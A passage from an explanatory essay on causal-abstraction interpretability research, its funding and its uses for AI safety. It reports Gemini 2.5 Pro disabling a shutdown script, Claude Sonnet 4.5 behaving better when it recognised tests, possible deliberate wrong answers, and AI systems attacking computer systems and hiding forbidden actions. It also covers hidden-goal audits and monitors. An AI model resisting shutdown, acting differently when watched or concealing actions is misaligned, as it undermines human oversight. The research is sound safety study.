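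| December 2023 | An AI alignment workshop in New Orleans | Mechanistic interpretability via causal abstraction |

In October 2023, shortly before he finished his doctorate, he started the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, a remote nonprofit that offered internships to students in other countries.

Geiger's (2023) New Orleans talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, lasted only a few minutes. He opened with hurricanes and brains as examples of systems with too many small variables to understand directly. When he reached interchange interventions, he told the audience, "You also might know it as activation patching." He claimed that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction, that probes and visualisations would not find the mechanisms people were looking for, and that the field needed benchmarks.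 He briefly mentioned natural language inference, the subject of his first experiments, as a complicated task with "some crazy tree structure".

By 2023 Geiger was already working with people from the safety community. That year he and Nanda co-wrote a paper on how language models represent sentiment. Nanda also co-wrote a critique of DAS the same year, and Geiger became a co-author of the published version, so the argument over "interpretability illusions" was partly between collaborators.

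In 2024 Geiger helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. The other organisers included Nanda; Lawrence Chan, who had worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood; and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University.

Geiger now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. He was still with his research group in January 2025, but that autumn he was one of three speakers from Goodfire in a Stanford course, where he lectured on causal interpretability, according to the company's *Stanford Guest Lectures*. In 2026 he was a senior author, affiliated with Goodfire, on Feucht and colleagues' study of how Llama adds months. He was also the first author of Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which argues that networks often store concepts along curves rather than straight lines. One of its notes cites Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers, the circuits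 articles and causal scrubbing as parts of a single literature on how networks compute.

Goodfire hopes that interpretability will lead to scientific discoveries as well as safer models. It reports finding a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers inside a model of epigenetic data.

His co-author Zhengxuan Wu, who worked with him on the DAS and Alpaca papers, finished a Stanford doctorate in computer science in 2026 and works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, where Nanda also works. Aryaman Arora, who co-wrote the framework paper, studied linguistics and computer science, interned at Redwood Research, and then began a doctorate in NLP at Stanford under Potts and Dan Jurafsky. His interests combined causal methods with ideas from linguistics.

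Christopher Potts remains a professor of linguistics at Stanford. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Potts, 2025) lists recent papers at ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP as well as at ICML and NeurIPS. In one of them, Potts, Sasha Boguraev and the linguist Kyle Mahowald used causal interventions to study how language models process English constructions such as questions with "what". The paper won an award at an NLP conference in 2025.

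In October 2026, a linguist and a safety researcher took the same side in a public argument, both sceptical of a claim from Goodfire, the company where Geiger works. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on individual neurons at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, published a post arguing that neural networks are less tangled than researchers had thought. For instance, one neuron that responds to both cars and cats seems to detect a V shape that they share. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts, the linguist, called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

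### Grants

The AI safety community provided money as well as people. According to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years for Geiger's group, awarded in September 2024. The grant was for interpretability research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, classed it under potential risks from advanced AI.

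This was probably not the group's first grant. A copy of Geiger's CV from April 2024, five months before the award date, lists Open Philanthropy funding for 2023 to 2025 as a grant to start the group, without giving an amount. This could be the same grant if the funder committed the money long before the official date, but the periods fit two separate grants better, since two years from September 2024 would run well into 2026.

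The same programme on AI risk paid for interpretability research by people with quite different backgrounds:

| Led by | Where | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Northeastern University | $1,095,017 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas | Harvard University | $1,000,000 over two years | Good Ventures |
| Christopher Potts | Stanford University | $743,500 | Good Ventures |
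| Atticus Geiger | His research group | $737,000 over two years | Good Ventures |
| Neel Nanda | Independent | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Over three-quarters of this $3.6 million went to universities. By 2024, the same source had funded both a linguistics professor and one of the best-known safety researchers for broadly the same kind of work.

The funder has continued to support academics under its new name, Coefficient Giving. In *Parasite Features*, Mahowald thanks it and the US National Science Foundation. He and his co-authors also thank Geiger for discussions, although the paper criticises the kind of test that Geiger helped to develop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) credits Coefficient Giving with supporting four of its authors, identified only by initials, including "YB", who is presumably Belinkov. Safety funders were one of several sources of money for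 that paper, which was also supported by the Israel Science Foundation, the European Research Council, the US military research agency DARPA and the carmaker Hyundai.

Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that money and eager students encouraged NLP researchers to call their work mechanistic. That is plausible, but it is much harder to show that the money changed what anyone studied.

In Geiger's case, the main methods came before the link to AI safety. His earliest listed research grant as a principal investigator came from Facebook and funded work on fair tests of language understanding in 2019 and 2020. He and his co-authors published interchange interventions in 2020 and connected them to causal abstraction in 2021. He presented DAS in April 2023, six months before his group opened. The Alpaca paper followed in May 2023 and gave AI safety as a reason for wanting explanations of language models.

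This order of events rules out the possibility that a safety funder paid linguists to invent a safety method. But a grant can still affect which projects a group takes on next, and researchers may describe their work with a future funder in mind. A funder worried about AI risk would also look for people whose methods already seemed useful, which would produce the same pattern of grants without changing anyone's research questions. Determining whether the funding influenced the research or only followed it would take evidence such as the original grant proposals or the later work of similar researchers whom the funder turned down.

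## What each community used the framework to ask

Causality theorists asked when a coarse causal description is legitimate, and the first linguistic experiments tested whether a network handled words like "not" systematically. Later studies used much the same interventions for other purposes. Linguists want to know how networks learn grammar, while a mixed group of researchers looks for mechanisms that many tasks share. AI safety researchers want to find dangers, including ones nobody has described in advance. Those are hard to find with a method that starts from a hypothesis.

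### How a language model learns grammar

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, had tested language models on many kinds of sentences but had paid little attention to their internal mechanisms. Interpretability researchers studied the mechanisms but tried out each new method on a dataset of its own. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tried to fix both problems with 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from an existing collection of grammar tests. Each task generates pairs of grammatical openings that differ in one feature:

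- "The author near the senators" should continue with "is".
- "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are".

The researchers replace one direction in the activations for the first sentence with its value from the second. They measure how far this moves the prediction from "is" to "are":

effect = log( [P(is) / P(are)] before × [P(are) / P(is)] after ).

If "is" has a probability of 0.8 and "are" has a probability of 0.1 before the swap, and the two values are reversed after it, the effect is log(8 × 8), or about 4.2. An effect of 0 means the swap did not change the ratio between the two probabilities.

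They compared seven ways of choosing the direction. Because distributed alignment search (DAS) can find structure that isn't there, they also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In the control version, the model has to continue one sentence with "dog" and the other with "give", and selectivity is again the real score minus the control score. These are some of the results for a Pythia model with one billion parameters:

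| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but much of its lead came from its ability to give whatever answers it was trained to give. The older probe had higher selectivity than DAS. Selectivity can exceed the effect because a swap can push the control answers the wrong way.

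Arora and colleagues then used DAS to study how the model learned to use "any". After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the next word can be "any", but after "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed" it has to be a word like "some". In the trained model, information about "no" moves first to "that", then to "has" and finally to "landed", where the model uses it to predict "any". In a copy saved after 1,000 training steps, the information went straight to "landed". The stop at "has" appeared by step 2,000 and the one at "that" by step 3,000.

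The model showed a similar pattern with questions. In "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", nothing may follow "of", because "who" already fills that role. The model's mechanism for this appeared by training step 2,000, and after step 10,000 it also passed information through the main verb. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learned both mechanisms in discrete stages. However, the copies of the model they describe are at least 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks sudden could have taken hundreds of steps.

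The high-level model here is much simpler than the tree of natural logic. It has one variable with two values, and the predicted answer is always the source sentence's answer. A successful swap therefore doesn't show whether the swapped representation records that the subject is plural or a decision to say "are". The experiment adds a map of where the information is at each layer and word, and how that map changes during training.

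### Keeping track of who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, including Geiger, tested a much richer hypothesis in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container, then asked a model what one of them believes a container holds. If neither character can see the other, the right answer about the other's container is "unknown".

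The researchers proposed that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. When the question comes, the model uses the numbers of the character and container to find the number of the drink, then uses that number to retrieve the drink's name, rather than carrying the name straight to the answer. The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. The model stores two copies of the same reference, one beside the information and one where the information will be used, and attention matches them up.

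Here is one of their tests, with a few details filled in. Both stories end by asking what Carla believes the cup contains.

- Base: Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The answer is "coffee".
- Source: Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water. The answer is "tea".

In the source story, the answer is the first drink. If the swapped state holds that position, the model should name the first drink in the base story, "beer", which is wrong for both stories. If the state holds the word, the model should say "tea". In Llama-3-70B, swapping the state at the last token gave "beer" between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" after layer 56. The model evidently replaces the position with the word between layers 52 and 56. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, and the answer changed to "tea" in all 80.

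The researchers then added sentences such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions". They took a story in which one character couldn't see the other and replaced some of the model's states with those from a story in which the character could. Replacing only the states for the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to a drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those for the question and answer had the same effect after layer 31. In the layers between, only replacing both worked. One would expect this if the model has made two copies of a reference and needs them to match.

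The first part of the mechanism has little to do with belief and would work just as well for the question "what did Carla put in the cup?" The mechanism involves belief only when one character watches another, and the evidence for that part is less complete. Because each story had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the visibility reference retrieves. They did find the mechanism in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters.

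### Whether a circle of months does any work

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds first and then converts the sum to a month. Their finding also bears on the more general question of whether a network that stores the months in a circle computes by moving around that circle.

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not have shown which algorithm the model used. Both algorithms have variables for the starting month, the number of months to add and the result, so DAS could have found all three in either case. The algorithms differ in how they treat sums such as 3 and 15. On a circle of twelve months, both are March, so the model would not need to represent them differently. When the researchers moved the states for such sums into ordinary addition problems, the model output different numbers.

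Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Probes detected the circle at the token for the month throughout the network. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not detect it reliably until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs by layer 18. In layer 18's feed-forward part, 28 of the neurons, about 0.2%, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

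The researchers also trained probes on plain addition and used them to change the sum in the other tasks. In "four months after March", for example, changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should turn "July" into "June". These changes moved the predictions towards the intended answers in every task. But the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, so the later layers may rely on more than these features.

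### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Both of these studies explain answers that a model has already given. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues, including Icard and Potts, asked whether such an explanation can predict when a model will be wrong on new kinds of input.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, reverses the usual interchange test. Suppose earlier work has found where a model stores whether the correct name came first or second in a sentence, and the model completes an unfamiliar sentence with the name that came first. The researchers copy the state at that location into sentences the model is known to handle correctly, such as the one about Mary and John. If the state means "first", the model should answer "Mary". Their confidence that the new answer is correct is the share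 of sentences in which the swap produces the predicted name.

They tried this on five tasks with Llama-3-8B and changed each task in two ways that made the model less accurate. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The second column uses the best of several ways to compute the model's confidence from its output probabilities. The third uses a probe trained on the last token of the prompt to recognise correct answers.

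| Task and change | Output confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Naming the recipient, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

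Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. On familiar inputs, the probe was often as good or better. On the price task, for example, it scored 0.96, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Probes therefore seem to have picked up signals of correctness that disappeared when the inputs changed, while the variables the model uses remained informative.

This is probably the best evidence so far that finding a causal variable is useful in practice. It also gives researchers a second way to choose between locations with similar IIAs. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes the variable there whether or not it then answers correctly.

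The method still requires someone to find the high-level model first. The exam questions range from law to algebra, and the only structure they shared was the multiple-choice format. The method's advantage on them was small. Huang and colleagues suggest that automated tools could propose the high-level models. Predicting whether Llama gets a price right is also very different from predicting whether a model will do something dangerous.

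### What safety researchers need to find out

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes starting with a network's components and looking for their roles from starting with a role and looking for the components that fill it. Causal abstraction is mostly suited to the second approach. Geiger, Nanda and Lindsey were among the paper's many co-authors, so the people who later changed their teams' priorities knew the framework well.

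Safety researchers have often wanted to find problems they had not already hypothesized. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic hoped to uncover new safety problems by reverse engineering language models, and perhaps to anticipate problems in models not yet built. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum author testingthewaters (2026) quotes this passage as a reminder of the field's purpose. Interchange interventions are little help with this kind of search, because researchers need a hypothesis before they can run one.

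Judging whether a model is deceiving someone looks more promising, since there is a hypothesis to test. A simple one has the same form as the algorithm for "not". Let K be 1 if the model internally represents "yes" as the true answer to a question, and let D be 1 if it intends to deceive. Then

answer = |K − D|.

Suppose the base has K = 1 and D = 1, and the source has K = 0 and D = 0. The model answers "no" (0) to both. Moving K from the source to the base should change the base's answer to "yes" (1). If it does, that would be good evidence that the model represents the truth separately from what it tells the user.

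D is hard to know. Anyone can see whether a sentence contains "not", but researchers are still trying to find out how to tell whether a model intends to deceive. They can train a model to deceive under known conditions so that they know D, although a model that learned to deceive on its own might do it differently.

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a related case at Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user planned to do harm. A score near one half could come from guessing or from deliberately giving some wrong answers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that features for harm and refusal together kept attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is stronger evidence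 about the cause than the wrong answers alone, and the researchers obtained it without a complete account of how Claude answers questions.

In an audit, researchers examine a model for hidden problems, usually before its release. In one exercise, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to find the goal without being told what it was. A tool for generating hypotheses is most useful at the start of an audit. Causal abstraction can help later, once the auditors suspect a particular goal and want to test whether it affects the model's behaviour.

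A monitor has to check a model's activity as it happens, often millions of times, so each check must use little compute. Counterfactual simulation uses a lot of compute because it runs the model again for every comparison sentence. A probe needs only the activations that the model has already computed. Researchers could use interventions in advance to choose what a probe should read, then run only the probe during monitoring.

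### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change priorities

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Networks also tend to compensate for altered parts, which made the results of interventions hard to interpret.

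The team now starts with a safety problem and picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that should show progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. They tested this causal hypothesis by changing only the prompt, without examining the model's activations.

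Their main example of success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of prompts, with very little understanding of how Claude decides that something is a test.

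Nanda and his co-authors would judge a high-level model in causal abstraction by what it lets researchers predict or do, and would not consider a high IIA enough on its own. They also hold work on toy networks and small models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because its results may not carry over to the best current models. Much of the evidence for causal abstraction comes from such work. But they count a correct prediction about an intervention as a useful test of understanding, and they acknowledge that ambitious reverse engineering might still succeed. Huang and colleagues' study, which compares causal variables with simpler methods on a practical task, is close to what they ask for.

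Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. His team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be revealing less about how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

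These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a question about its internal variables. Investigators can answer it for one incident without explaining everything else the network does. Lindsey's team also wants to describe models at different levels of abstraction, which fits causal abstraction well, but a description in ordinary language may not be precise enough to predict the result of a swap.

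Some of the new tools could supply the hypotheses that causal abstraction lacks. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in text, including some that contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, fits a table to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Researchers could use interchange interventions to test those steps as candidate variables.

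### The renewed case for single neurons

Goodfire has moved in a different direction. In autumn 2026 it published two posts arguing that single neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. testingthewaters summarises three arguments from one of them:

- In a model that uses only some of its parts for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.
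- Most neurons respond in one kind of context and for one reason.
- Automatically written descriptions of neurons predict when they will be active.

If this holds up, it would help with overly flexible maps, because a researcher who can match variables only to whole neurons has much less freedom to invent a connection. Llama does addition with 28 neurons, which suggests that matching variables to whole neurons can work for at least some mechanisms.

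But a list of well-described neurons is not a high-level model, because it may show that one neuron responds to dates and another to sums without showing how the network combines them. Like a successful probe, a description that predicts when a neuron is active doesn't establish what the neuron does to the output. The figure for removed activations comes from an intervention, but it is an average over ordinary text, so a rare behaviour could depend on some of the removed activations and barely affect the figure. This matters because, as testingthewaters points out, much of the original worry was about new behaviour in unexpected situations.

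Investors and AI companies have taken an interest anyway. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work at Goodfire.

### Why some researchers still want deeper explanations

The pragmatic turn drew objections at once. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that requiring a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. The disagreement is partly about how much time is left, because a theory that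 takes twenty years to develop is of little use if dangerous systems arrive in five.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers have to beat simple methods on a benchmark, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it explains anything. The post gives the example of tools that translate activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had. Lindsey's team uses such tools in monitors but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

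The work on Sonnet 4.5 also shows why it may be necessary to explain better how a successful intervention works. Nanda and his co-authors warn that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention works by suppressing the recognition of tests or through side effects. Several directions stopped Claude from mentioning that it was being tested without making it behave any worse. The 8% figure is a good estimate of Claude's behaviour outside tests only if the chosen direction changed Claude's belief that it was being tested and little else.

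A high-level model could help here without being complete. For Sonnet 4.5, it might need only two variables, one for "this is a test" and one for the request. Copying the first variable's value from a realistic prompt into an obvious test should make Claude act as it does in the realistic case, without changing its answers to unrelated questions. If those answers changed too, the researchers would have reason to doubt the 8%.
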